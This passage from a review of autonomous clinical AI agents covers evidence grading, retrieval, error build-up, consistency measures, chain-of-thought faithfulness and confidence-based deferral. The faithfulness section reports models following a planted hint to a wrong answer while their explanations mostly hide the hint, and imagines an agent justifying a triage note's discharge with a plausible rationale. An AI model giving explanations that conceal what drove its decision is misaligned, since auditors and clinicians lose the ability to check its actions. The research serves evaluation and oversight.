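Many guideline bodies use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, start at high, and observational studies start at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have design flaws, contradict each other or are too small, if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished, or if the patients or treatments differ from those in question. They can also raise it, for example when an effect is very large.

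The panel decides separately how strongly to recommend the treatment. A strong recommendation suits nearly all patients in the group, while a conditional one depends on the patient's circumstances and wishes. An agent needs this information to decide how freely to act. If it treats a conditional recommendation based on low-certainty evidence as settled and places the order, its confidence has no basis even though its citation is accurate. Models handle changes to these grades poorly. In Zeng and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of the revisions that altered a recommendation's strength or certainty, compared with 3.0% of those that added a new recommendation.

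A decision can also be plainly wrong even when its citation is correct. For example, the agent might send our patient home with cefalexin and cite NICE, which lists it as a first-choice oral antibiotic. The source exists, it supports the claim, and a guideline committee reviewed the evidence behind it. But if the patient has signs of sepsis, NICE advises sending them to hospital. The agent chose a suitable tablet without checking whether a tablet was enough.

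In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems recall clinical guidelines with how well they apply them. They tested ten systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the clinical search tool OpenEvidence, on three kinds of task in Chinese. Every system correctly answered at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions about guideline recommendations. On 852 written cases that stated the clinical question and supplied the necessary facts, the systems earned between 29% and 66% of the available points. They earned between 18% and 45% on the remaining 365 tasks, which each presented a real laboratory report with little context and no stated problem.

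On the laboratory reports, the systems earned an average of 77% of the points for picking out the important findings, 37% for applying evidence to the patient, 17% for matching the findings to evidence and 16% for the final recommendation. The matching score is probably too harsh, because a system had to state the rule and name a source for it. A model that used the right rule without stating it lost those points, which may be why every system scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it. The three kinds of task also differ in format, and longer answers tended to score higher, but the gap between near-perfect recall of guidelines and these results is too wide for those factors alone to explain. An autonomous agent mostly faces the third kind of task, since nobody tells it which question the patient's results raise.

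Whether a guideline applies depends on the location as well as the patient. NICE and the IDSA rank antibiotics for kidney infection differently, and resistance varies between regions, so an agent in Nairobi that correctly cites an American guideline may still choose a drug that fails there. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions, stating their location each time. They rated about 88% of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate, but searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than searches from elsewhere. The study was exploratory, with only 80 evaluations, and the researchers rated the answers themselves.

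### When many models read the same evidence

One way to catch a bad use of evidence is to compare answers from several models. This works best if the models make different mistakes. Retrieval can make their mistakes more alike, because a misleading passage can mislead every model that reads it.

*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa et al., 2026) tested this with 34 models and 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. The models ranged from the old GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which now have successors too. Each model first answered without help. Then an agentic system repeatedly searched a curated radiology reference and wrote a neutral report on each question and its answer options. Every model received the same report and answered again.

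| | Without retrieval | With the shared report |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the 34 models | 74% | 81% |
| Typical share of models choosing the most popular answer | 85% | 97% |
| Questions where the most popular answer was wrong | 16 | 20 |
| Questions with a strong consensus and few correct models | 1 | 3 |

Retrieval improved the models' results considerably on average. Small models gained most, with Ministral-8B rising from 54% to 76%, but some large ones also gained, including Gemini 3.1 Pro (82% to 91%) and GPT-5.2 (79% to 87%). DeepSeek-R1, the best model without retrieval, fell from 88% to 84%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

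Yet a majority vote among the 34 models would have done slightly worse with the report, getting 149 questions right instead of 153. The four-question difference may be chance, but the vote didn't improve even though the average model gained seven points. The report mainly helped individual models catch up with the majority. On 11 questions, it increased agreement while the most popular answer was wrong, and in the worst case the share of models with the right answer fell by 79 percentage points.

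With the report, the most popular answer was typically chosen by 97% of the models when it was right and 59% when it was wrong, so a split vote was still a good warning sign. The danger is the few questions where nearly all models agree on a wrong answer, because there is no split to warn of the error. The radiologists classed 72% of the incorrect outputs as moderately or highly severe, but the three raters agreed barely more often than expected by chance, so that figure deserves little weight.

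Suppose the search for our patient returns only the outdated guideline. A second and a third model that read the same passages will probably approve the same antibiotic, and the agent's log will contain three approvals based on one document. A second model meant to check the first should run its own search, preferably in a different collection, or at least answer once before it sees the retrieved passages.

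### Do strong models still need retrieval?

The GPT-4o results could be used to argue that retrieval helps only weak models. On this view, a model that has already learned the medical literature gains little from 16 passages, most of them irrelevant, and may be distracted by them.

Kim and colleagues' later tests of nine models support this. On 2,374 medical exam and knowledge questions, ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy for six of the models. GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, lost 2.6 percentage points on these questions and 5.0 on 1,278 published clinical cases from JAMA. Searching with a draft answer and filtering out irrelevant passages recovered most of the loss, but GPT-5.4 still scored 1.0 point lower on both tests than it did without retrieval. Llama-3.1-8B gained 6.6 and 5.0 points from the same improvements. Models that did better without retrieval generally gained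 less. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) reports only modest gains even for five open models, across four search methods and four collections.

These tests are biased, however, because exam questions and published cases mostly cover established knowledge that a strong model has already seen. Kim and colleagues point out that the best reasons for retrieval are recently changed guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and the patient's record, which such benchmarks rarely include. They also tested a single search per question, not an agent that decides whether and how often to search. In the radiology study, which used repeated searches in a curated source, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still gained eight or nine points.

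Rare problems are another exception. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 639 questions based on published reports of unusual patients for whom the standard options had run out. GPT-5.2 gave the expected answer to 56% of them alone and 82% with retrieved case reports. The test favoured retrieval because the 53,617 searchable reports included those used to write the questions, although the researchers had changed details such as the patient's age. The 82% therefore reflects performance when the answer is in the collection, which a hospital cannot count on. A case report is also weak evidence, since it describes what happened to one patient. An agent that finds one has reason to consider a treatment, but rarely enough reason to start it unsupervised.

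Tests of commercial evidence tools seem directly relevant to the objection, but their results contradict each other. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which both rely heavily on retrieval. On 500 exam questions, GPT-5 scored 96.2%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On 500 open-ended health questions from HealthBench, GPT-5 scored 97.0% and the two tools about 75%. The grader was GPT-4.1, from the same company as GPT-5, and some of the questions may have been in the models' training data.

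A later version of the study, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that this version added 100 questions based on real physicians' queries, with 12 physicians as blinded judges, and that the general models won again. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest, but the researchers stood by their work. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* also reports higher ratings for a general model, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, than for OpenEvidence or the certified medical device Prof. Valmed.

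In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 real clinical questions. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 21.1 points. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources.

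That last result is weaker evidence for specialised retrieval than it seems, because the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without their citations and could judge only how well sourced they sounded. The group that did see citations gave broadly similar results. The questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company ran the survey. It contacted 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed the survey. The researchers had no affiliation with the company, planned the analysis in advance and published the data. OpenEvidence also led on questions from HealthBench, by a smaller margin.

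None of these product comparisons can show whether strong models need retrieval, because the products differ in many other ways. In Feng and colleagues' study, the general models could also search the web. A tool's rank can also vary widely by task. Among the ten systems Zhao and colleagues compared, OpenEvidence came first on the laboratory reports and seventh on the written cases.

The objection therefore holds for textbook knowledge, where poor retrieval can make a strong model worse, but not for new, local or rare facts, all of which an agent will need if it treats patients for years. Retrieval also gives a later reviewer sources to inspect, which a model's memory does not. But if about half the citations are irrelevant, they are little use, so developers need to measure and improve how well citations support the system's claims. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing each system with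 the same model without retrieval, on cases like those it will handle, and repeating the comparison whenever the model, the search software or the document collection changes.

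## How errors build up over many steps

Even an agent that finds the right facts and guideline must act correctly many times in a row to treat one patient. For the 68-year-old, the steps run from asking about the penicillin reaction to confirming that the antibiotic order went through. *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) turned published reports of rare diseases into simulated patients, and a typical case took 20 to 30 decisions.

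### The arithmetic of 25 steps

The simplest model of such a case assumes that the agent has to get all *n* steps right, that every step has the same probability *p* of success, and that success at one step doesn't affect the others. The chance that all *n* steps succeed is then *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 25, this is about 78%, so an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step would make at least one error with more than one patient in five. To get 99% of whole cases right, it would need a *p* of about 0.9996, or one error in 2,500 steps.

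These figures assume that nobody corrects errors. If a check catches and corrects 80% of errors before they matter, the chance that a step ends wrong falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance that all 25 steps end correctly is about 95% (0.998²⁵).

| Success per step | All 25 steps right, no repair | All 25 steps right, 80% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28% | 78% |
| 99% | 78% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
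| 99.96% | 99% | 99.8% |

A check that repairs 80% of errors cuts the error rate to a fifth, provided it leaves correct steps alone. But if an agent gets 99% of steps right and the check also wrongly overturns 1% of those correct steps, the share of steps that end up correct is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.9881. Over 25 steps, the agent then gets only 74% of whole cases right, compared with 78% without the check. Correct steps outnumber errors by 99 to 1, so even a 1% rate of false alarms introduces more errors than the check repairs.

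None of this model's assumptions hold in real cases. Steps differ in importance. Asking about vomiting twice does no harm, but misreading kidney function can lead to the wrong dose. If only 5 of the 25 steps could change the outcome, an agent with 99% success per step would get 95% of cases right without repairing any errors. Steps also differ in difficulty, and one necessary step with 80% success limits success on the whole case to at most 80%.

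Errors also share causes. One outdated creatinine value can lead the agent to misjudge the patient's kidney function, sepsis and drug dose. When errors cluster in the same patients, more cases are free of them. If all the errors fell on the same 1% of patients, 99% of cases would be error-free instead of 78%. But shared causes also make errors harder to correct, because a check based on the same wrong value will not catch the wrong dose.

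An early omission can do damage that the model doesn't capture, because it changes what the agent asks later. Fever and flank pain can also come from a stone that blocks an infected kidney, an emergency that needs drainage as well as antibiotics. An agent that never considers a stone may not order the scan that would show it. Every later step can then be correct for a simple kidney infection, so checking those steps finds no error, and the patient still gets the wrong treatment.

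### Success in every run

Chances of success also multiply when an agent repeats a whole case. The measure pass^k, which extends Pass^3 to any number of runs, is the share of cases that the agent gets right in all *k* runs. The steady agent described earlier always fails with the same tenth of patients, so its pass^5 is still 90%. The erratic agent fails one time in ten with every patient, so its pass^5 drops to 0.9⁵, or 59%.

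Developers sometimes report pass@k, the share of cases that the agent gets right at least once in *k* runs. This is much more flattering than pass^k, the share it gets right in all *k* runs. An agent that succeeds half the time on every case has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%. A patient can benefit from one correct run among several only if someone knows which run was right. On the cases in *TrustMed-RL* that earlier tests had shown to be solvable, the trained model was right 41.7% of the time on average but reached the correct diagnosis at least once in three runs for 61.9%.

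Used alongside the average, pass^k distinguishes the steady agent from the erratic one. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long healthcare workflows, treats pass^3 as the number that matters in practice because such workflows must succeed on every individual case. This slightly overstates its importance, since each patient normally gets one run and both agents would treat one patient in ten wrongly.

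Pass^k scores from different benchmarks may not be comparable. With three runs per task, *CHI-Bench* gives credit only if all three succeed, whereas *PhysicianBench* cubes the observed success rate, so two successes out of three earn about 30% credit. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every run would average 73% under the *CHI-Bench* formula and 80% under the *PhysicianBench* formula.

An agent can also be consistently wrong. Chatrath and colleagues split the cases on which all runs agree into those the agent always gets right, which pass^k measures, and those where it repeats the same wrong verdict. The second group limits how much confidence agreement between runs can justify.

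Rabanser and colleagues found their agents inconsistent even though they had set the models' randomness to zero wherever the provider allowed it. One cause was that servers group requests differently from moment to moment. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. The agents also tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order. For the 68-year-old, that could mean giving the antibiotic before taking the urine sample.

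Several models also did much worse on the open-ended tasks, which involved searching the web and handling files, when the researchers rephrased the request without changing its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that interpreting the request slightly differently at the start can lead the agent to search differently, and that each later step adds to the misunderstanding. Most leading models handled rephrasing well on customer-service tasks, where few actions are possible. Clinical work includes both tasks with a fixed form, such as ordering a drug, and open-ended ones, such as taking a history.

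Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving an agent's accuracy won't necessarily make it consistent. An agent that is always right is also always consistent, but one that is sometimes wrong can be either steady or erratic. Their evidence comes from 165 general-assistance tasks and 26 airline-service tasks, so it doesn't show how often current models are inconsistent in medicine.

The medical evidence shows that an agent's score can stay stable while its behaviour changes. In five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol in *ClinSeekAgent*, the overall score had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points, although many individual answers changed. In one arm of *Same Patient, Different Order*, the agent placed orders in 43 tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed across five runs under identical conditions. In 28 of these tasks, the differences included a coded value, a dose or the substance to be tested. Yet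 the benchmark marked all five runs as failures in 22 of the 43 tasks. The model in that arm was small, compressed and set to add randomness, so these rates are weak evidence about leading models. But no pass^k figure based on pass-or-fail verdicts can distinguish an agent that repeats one mistake from an agent that makes five different ones.

### Scoring the path as well as the answer

Two agents might both admit the 68-year-old and start the same suitable antibiotic, though only one first asked about the penicillin reaction and took the urine sample. The other happened to choose a drug that the patient tolerates. A test that scores only the final decision gives both agents full marks. Scoring the trajectory also checks whether the agent gathered the necessary evidence, in a safe order, and revised its decision when a result warranted it.

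Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, show that accuracy on the final diagnosis can hide poor performance at earlier steps. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 case descriptions from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in stages, with questions about the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), tests, final diagnosis and treatment. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group whose researchers led the study, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information. However, models often failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis.

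The 80% figure exaggerates the weakness. A model got full credit only if it included every correct condition and no incorrect one, so errors build up over the options as they do over many steps. A model that judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time gets the whole list right only 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of the time. In the researchers' regression on accuracy, questions about the differential diagnosis scored about 21 percentage points below questions about the final diagnosis, a real but much smaller gap. Rao and colleagues also switched off web search and left the models' optional reasoning modes off, so the results describe basic versions of models that newer ones have since replaced.

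The gap still matters for an autonomous agent. In the case descriptions, a model that left the right disease off its list still received the next set of test results, which often pointed to that disease. An agent that has to order the tests itself might never see those results.

Rao and colleagues combined the stages into one number by plotting each model's five scores on a radar chart and measuring the area, which penalises uneven performance. The areas ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 of the maximum, while overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. The areas are more spread out mostly because area grows with the square of the scores, and the two measures rank the models almost identically. Separate scores for each stage are more informative.

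*TrustMed-RL* scores the agent's path to a diagnosis more directly. The agent interviews a simulated patient, chooses among 21 physical examinations and 42 tests, consults specialists from eight departments and searches the medical literature. The software reveals a finding only if the agent takes the action that produces it. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues count a diagnosis as fully successful only if it is correct and the agent obtained at least half of the available test findings. They ran 2,500 cases.

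| Model | Correct diagnosis | Correct, with at least half of the test findings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 25.7% |
| TrustMed-RL (8 billion parameters) | 37.1% | 32.5% |
| The same small model before training | 16.3% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o and the trained model are about equal when judged on diagnosis alone, but GPT-4o reached a third of its correct diagnoses with fewer than half of the findings. GPT-5 scored higher than both, on diagnosis alone and under the stricter standard that also requires half of the findings, but a fifth of its correct diagnoses did not meet that standard.

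The threshold of half the findings is crude, though. Published case reports list many tests that turned out not to matter, so a model that recognises a disease early and stops testing loses credit. TrustMed-RL's training also favours it on this measure. A correct diagnosis earned 10% of the reward if the agent had obtained none of the specialist reports on the case's images, 55% if it had obtained a quarter of them and the full amount if it had obtained them all. The trained model used 17.8 turns per case on examinations and tests, compared with 12.8 for GPT-5, yet both averaged 8.5 actions that revealed something new. In a hospital, the extra turns could mean delays, expense and unnecessary procedures.

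Zhan, Jiao and colleagues therefore asked two senior physicians to review 200 trajectories that had ended in an accepted diagnosis. The physicians gave 83% of them at least 4 out of 5 for grounding in the evidence, 79% for interpreting findings and 72% for using evidence and revising the diagnosis. Only 67% got at least 4 for all three, so about a third had a noticeable weakness in at least one area.

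### Going back after a wrong turn

The repair calculation assumed a check that catches 80% of errors. *Clinical Agents* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a real system recovers from a wrong start. A coordinating model, GPT-5.2 in the main tests, sends each case to specialised agents and keeps a shared list of evidence and possible diagnoses. After each new hypothesis, it lists any important evidence that is still missing and goes back to the stage that could supply it, such as reading the scans or taking the history. The system chooses its next action by trying out several continuations and preferring those that shorten the list of missing evidence or raise the model's confidence.

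When the first hypothesis was wrong, the system went back in 83% of cases and eventually reached the correct diagnosis in 64%. If every error in the 25-step model had a 64% chance of repair, the share of cases that end without an error would rise from 78% to 91%. This estimate is rough because Ge and colleagues measured recovery from wrong diagnoses, not from individual errors, and allowed at most four rounds of coordination per case.

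The final diagnoses also improved much less than one would expect from the recovery rate. A second model graded them from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning partially accurate. The system averaged 3.0, compared with 2.9 for GPT-5.2 working through the same stages in a fixed order. Test ordering improved more. The overlap between the system's tests and the reference list (shared items divided by all items on either list) rose from 0.39 to 0.48. Backtracking seems to help an agent collect evidence more than interpret it.

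Part of this limit arises because the system goes back in response to missing evidence, so a wrong hypothesis that seems well supported may not trigger a return. The model that made the mistake must also detect the missing evidence, and sometimes that evidence is unavailable. In one case of advanced cervical cancer, the system went back twice and correctly identified what was missing, but the record did not contain the examinations needed to confirm several conditions. An agent with a live patient could order those examinations if the patient can wait. A system that revises its diagnoses can also change a correct one to a wrong one, and the recovery rate misses these errors because it covers only cases that started wrong.

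Repeating an analysis helps less than looking for new evidence. Ge and colleagues ran the fixed sequence seven times per case and took a majority vote. This raised the average score over all stages from 0.452 to 0.458, while the full system reached 0.511 and processed less than a quarter as much text. If errors in separate runs were independent, voting should have removed many of them. The small gain suggests that the errors share causes, as one would expect when the same model reads the same case.

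Training for better diagnoses can weaken an agent's ability to catch errors. In some *TrustMed-RL* tests, the software returned an image of the wrong body part. Before reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, the model caught 73.3% of these mismatches. Afterwards it caught 52.6%, although its diagnostic accuracy had risen from 24.7% to 37.1%. GPT-5 caught 88.7%. The mismatches weren't identical across models, so the comparison isn't exact, but a developer who tracked only diagnostic accuracy would have missed the decline in error detection.

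### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

A trajectory usually contains a chain of thought, which is text in which the model explains its steps. This explanation may not be the reason for each action, because the model produces its answer from everything in its input, including the original question, and nothing forces the answer to depend on the explanation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the relevant information passes through it on the way from the question to the answer. If the information instead passes directly from the question to the answer, the explanation can be sensible, and even correct, without having produced the answer.

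*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 medical exam questions and three commercial models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered the questions and explained its reasoning in steps. The researchers then blanked out the part of the question that corresponded to one step, asked again, and repeated this for every step. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Removals corrected ChatGPT's wrong answers at a higher rate than they made its right answers wrong, but it had originally answered only eight questions wrong. For the other two models, the difference between these rates could be due to chance.

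The 10% figure may understate how much of the reasoning mattered. A question often contains several clues to the same disease, and a model that uses all of them may still answer correctly without one. But the models ran at their default settings, which can produce different answers to identical questions, so some of the changes may have been unrelated to the missing step.

In a second experiment, which gives clearer evidence, the researchers added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When the line pointed to a wrong option, ChatGPT chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, although all three had answered between 86% and 92% of the questions correctly without a hint. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases. ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did, so a reader would have seen a medical argument for the wrong answer and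 no sign that a hint had prompted it. A third experiment tried to bias the models by always placing the correct answer second in the examples, but this had almost no effect.

In a hospital, the hint might be a triage note that reads "simple urinary infection, can go home". An agent could follow the note, send the 68-year-old home and justify the decision with a convincing paragraph about stable blood pressure. Following a colleague's note isn't always wrong, and a model could reasonably treat a line naming the correct answer as information from the user. But because the explanation omits the note, an auditor wouldn't know to question it.

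Researchers disagree about how to interpret such tests. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply whose title states that reasoning "can be faithful without hint verbalization", and another paper arguing that results depend on how one measures faithfulness. Afolabi and colleagues detected mentions of the hint by searching for fixed word patterns, a method that matched human judgement in spot checks but could miss subtle mentions. Other tests edit the model's written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical models that read images, objects that earlier tests of this kind don't control for a model's tendency to defer to whatever text it receives. If an edited explanation changes the answer, the model may simply be following the new text.

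These disputes are about how often explanations are unfaithful, but an auditor only needs to know that a good explanation doesn't prove why the agent acted. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that a checklist can verify what a model stated but not why, so testing faithfulness requires changing something and observing the result. The explanation can still reveal a mistake, such as a wrong creatinine value. But to establish what the agent did, the auditor should rely on the log of searches, results and orders, provided that ordinary software writes it rather than the model.

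To find out why the agent acted, the auditor can rerun the case. Suppose the agent explains that it avoided co-amoxiclav because of the patient's collapse after penicillin. The auditor runs the case ten times with the discharge letter and ten times without it, removing every other mention of the reaction from the second set. If the agent avoids the drug only when the letter is present, the decision depends on the letter. If it avoids the drug in all twenty runs, the letter wasn't necessary for the decision, despite the agent's explanation. One run with the letter and one without would not be enough, because the orders can differ between identical runs. The reruns also have to use a copy of the record so that the test orders don't reach the pharmacy.

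## Estimating when the agent should hand a case to a clinician

An auditor can take days to rerun a case, but the agent has to assess its own decision before the order reaches the pharmacy, then either act or defer to a clinician. Under selective autonomy, it acts alone only when its confidence passes a set threshold. The threshold depends on how much harm an error could do, and the confidence has to be based on something software can measure when the decision is made.

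### The deferral rule

Let *R* be the cost of a clinician's review and *E* the cost of a wrong decision, in the same units. If the agent acts with a probability *p* of being right, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*E*. If it defers, the cost is *R*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*E* is less than *R*, so the agent should act alone only if

*p* > 1 − *R*/*E*

If avoiding one error is worth 100 clinician reviews, the agent needs at least 99% confidence to act without a review. At 95% confidence, acting alone on 100 patients would save 100 reviews but cause about five errors, which would be worth 500 reviews to avoid. Researchers call this way of setting the threshold Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied when a character-recognition machine should decline to answer.

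One patient can need several thresholds. The costs below are invented for the 68-year-old with the kidney infection.

| Decision | Cost of an error, in reviews | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or ten days of antibiotic | 5 | 80% |
| Which tablet, with a check at 48 hours | 20 | 95% |
| Which antibiotic, given the penicillin reaction | 100 | 99% |
| Home or hospital, with possible sepsis | 1,000 | 99.9% |

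*R* includes any harm from waiting for a review. If no doctor is free for two hours and the patient may have sepsis, *R* rises and the threshold falls. The rule also assumes that the clinician decides correctly, but *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when told that a model had abstained than when they had no model.

The rule only works if the agent's confidence is calibrated. An agent that reports 99% confidence but is right 95% of the time will act on cases where it should defer. This happens even if it ranks its cases perfectly, because a ranking doesn't show which cases have a 99% chance of being right.

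Current models' stated confidence is too imprecise for such a threshold. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 medical exam questions and measured their expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both since superseded, did best, but even their gaps of about 6 percentage points are larger than the difference between 99% and 95%. Gemini 2.5 had a gap of 9.4 points despite ranking second in accuracy. Averaged over the models, the gap ranged from 4.1 points for skin questions to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, though with only 100 questions per specialty, chance alone would produce some gap.

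### Where a confidence signal can come from

Researchers usually compare confidence signals by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking. AUC measures discrimination and is unaffected by poor calibration.

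One source of a confidence estimate is the probability that the model computes for each possible next token (a piece of text). On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as a confidence score for that answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, all now old, on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o's token probability separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.70 for the confidence it stated when asked. An open diagnosis is harder to score this way because the probability is split between terms with the same meaning, such as "pyelonephritis" and "kidney infection". Some companies also withhold token probabilities from users.

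The model's wording is easier to obtain, because software can prompt the model for a confidence figure or count hedges such as "possibly" and "suggests". But models often sound sure when they are wrong. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits of medical image models in which the average stated confidence on wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97.

Developers can run the same case several times and measure how much the results agree, which requires no access to the model's internals. The runs need to be independent for this to work. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with panels of three AI agents answering exam questions. Each agent voted, read a summary of all three analyses and voted again. Agreement in the first vote detected wrong final answers with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.69, compared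 with only 0.54 to 0.57 for agreement in the second.

This is because dissenters tended to join the majority whether or not it was right. When a lone dissenter had the only correct answer, it switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases. On the English-language questions, unanimous answers after the discussion were correct 81% to 94% of the time if the first vote had also been unanimous, but only 58% to 63% if it had been split two to one. A developer who uses several agents should therefore use the votes the agents cast before reading each other's work to decide when to hand a case to a clinician.

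The agent's trajectory offers further signals, such as error messages and searches that return nothing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that good calibration at each step is a poor predictor of whether the whole trajectory will succeed, and that a score at the last step comes too late to prevent earlier mistakes. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) therefore uses token probabilities from every step. Gathering more evidence doesn't necessarily improve calibration. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) cites a finding that evidence-gathering tools make agents overconfident, while verification tools can reduce this overconfidence.

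### A test on 551 emergency cases

*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, September 2026) is the most direct test of selective autonomy in a clinical agent. The study used 551 emergency cases from a hospital in Boston, covering seven conditions that included pneumonia, appendicitis and urinary tract infection. The agent questioned a simulated patient, requested examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports, and submitted one diagnosis with its reasoning. It ran on GLM-4.5-Air, an open model that a hospital can host itself, and worked through each case five times.

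To measure agreement among the five diagnoses, software scored how similar each of the ten pairs was in meaning and averaged the scores. An average of 0.90 means that the diagnoses were very similar, not that they had a 90% chance of being right.

Agreement on the diagnosis had an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for token probability. Hedging in the stated reasoning had some predictive value, with an AUC of 0.792. The density of medical terms in the reasoning scored 0.426, slightly worse than chance, so a technical-sounding explanation did not indicate a correct diagnosis.

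Zhang and colleagues then simulated deferral with a threshold of 0.90. The agent kept 272 cases and got 3 wrong, an accuracy of 98.9%. It deferred the other 279, and 49 of those diagnoses were wrong. Clinicians would have reviewed 230 correct diagnoses to find those 49 errors, but the error rate was 17.6% among deferred cases and 1.1% among the rest. Token probability separated correct from incorrect diagnoses less well. With a threshold of 0.98 on that measure, the agent kept only 22.5% of cases, at 97.6% accuracy.

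Three errors are too few for a precise estimate of the error rate. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for 3 errors in 272 patients runs from 0.4% to 3.2%, or from about one patient in 270 to one in 31. To show how much this uncertainty affects the deferral rule, the table applies the rule to Zhang and colleagues' results with 3, 5 and 10 runs per case, counting one error as equal to 100 reviews. It ignores the cost of computing and assumes that reviewers catch every error.

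| Policy | Cases the agent handles | Errors among them | Cases reviewed | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent handles everything | 551 | 52 | 0 | 5,200 |
| Clinicians review everything | 0 | 0 | 551 | 551 |
| Agreement over 3 runs | 285 | 7 | 266 | 966 |
| Agreement over 5 runs | 272 | 3 | 279 | 579 |
| Agreement over 10 runs | 255 | 1 | 296 | 396 |

At this ratio, the five-run policy is slightly worse than reviewing every patient, because 98.9% is just below the 99% the rule requires. The ten-run policy is better, but the difference between one error and three could be due to chance, and ten runs take twice as much computing. If an error were only as bad as 20 reviews, all three agreement policies would beat full review. The rule also applies to each case separately, whereas the 98.9% is an average, and cases just above the agreement threshold are probably less reliable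 than those in which all five diagnoses match.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent with worse information by withholding the medical history from the simulated patient, which then made up symptoms. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Agreement, which had an AUC of 0.875, also dropped sharply, so a fixed threshold on it would have sent more cases to clinicians as the evidence got worse. Token probability fell much less, and for pneumonia it rose while accuracy declined.

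Results were weaker on VivaBench, a set of 990 harder cases from published reports in ten groups of specialties. With another open model, Qwen-3.5, the AUC for agreement was 0.719. At the best threshold tested, the agent would have handled 32.0% of cases alone, with 89.9% accuracy on those cases.

A hospital can't simply copy the threshold of 0.90. Changing the software that compares diagnoses raised the share of cases scoring at least 0.85 from 62.6% to 73.9% without improving accuracy. Changing the model's randomness setting also shifted the results. Accuracy was lower for older patients, and an exploratory analysis suggested that this might also be true among the cases the agent keeps, so a hospital should check a threshold separately for each age group.

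The test covered only diagnoses, but an autonomous agent also places orders. For a drug order, the drug, dose and timing would also need to match across runs.

### Mistakes that every run repeats

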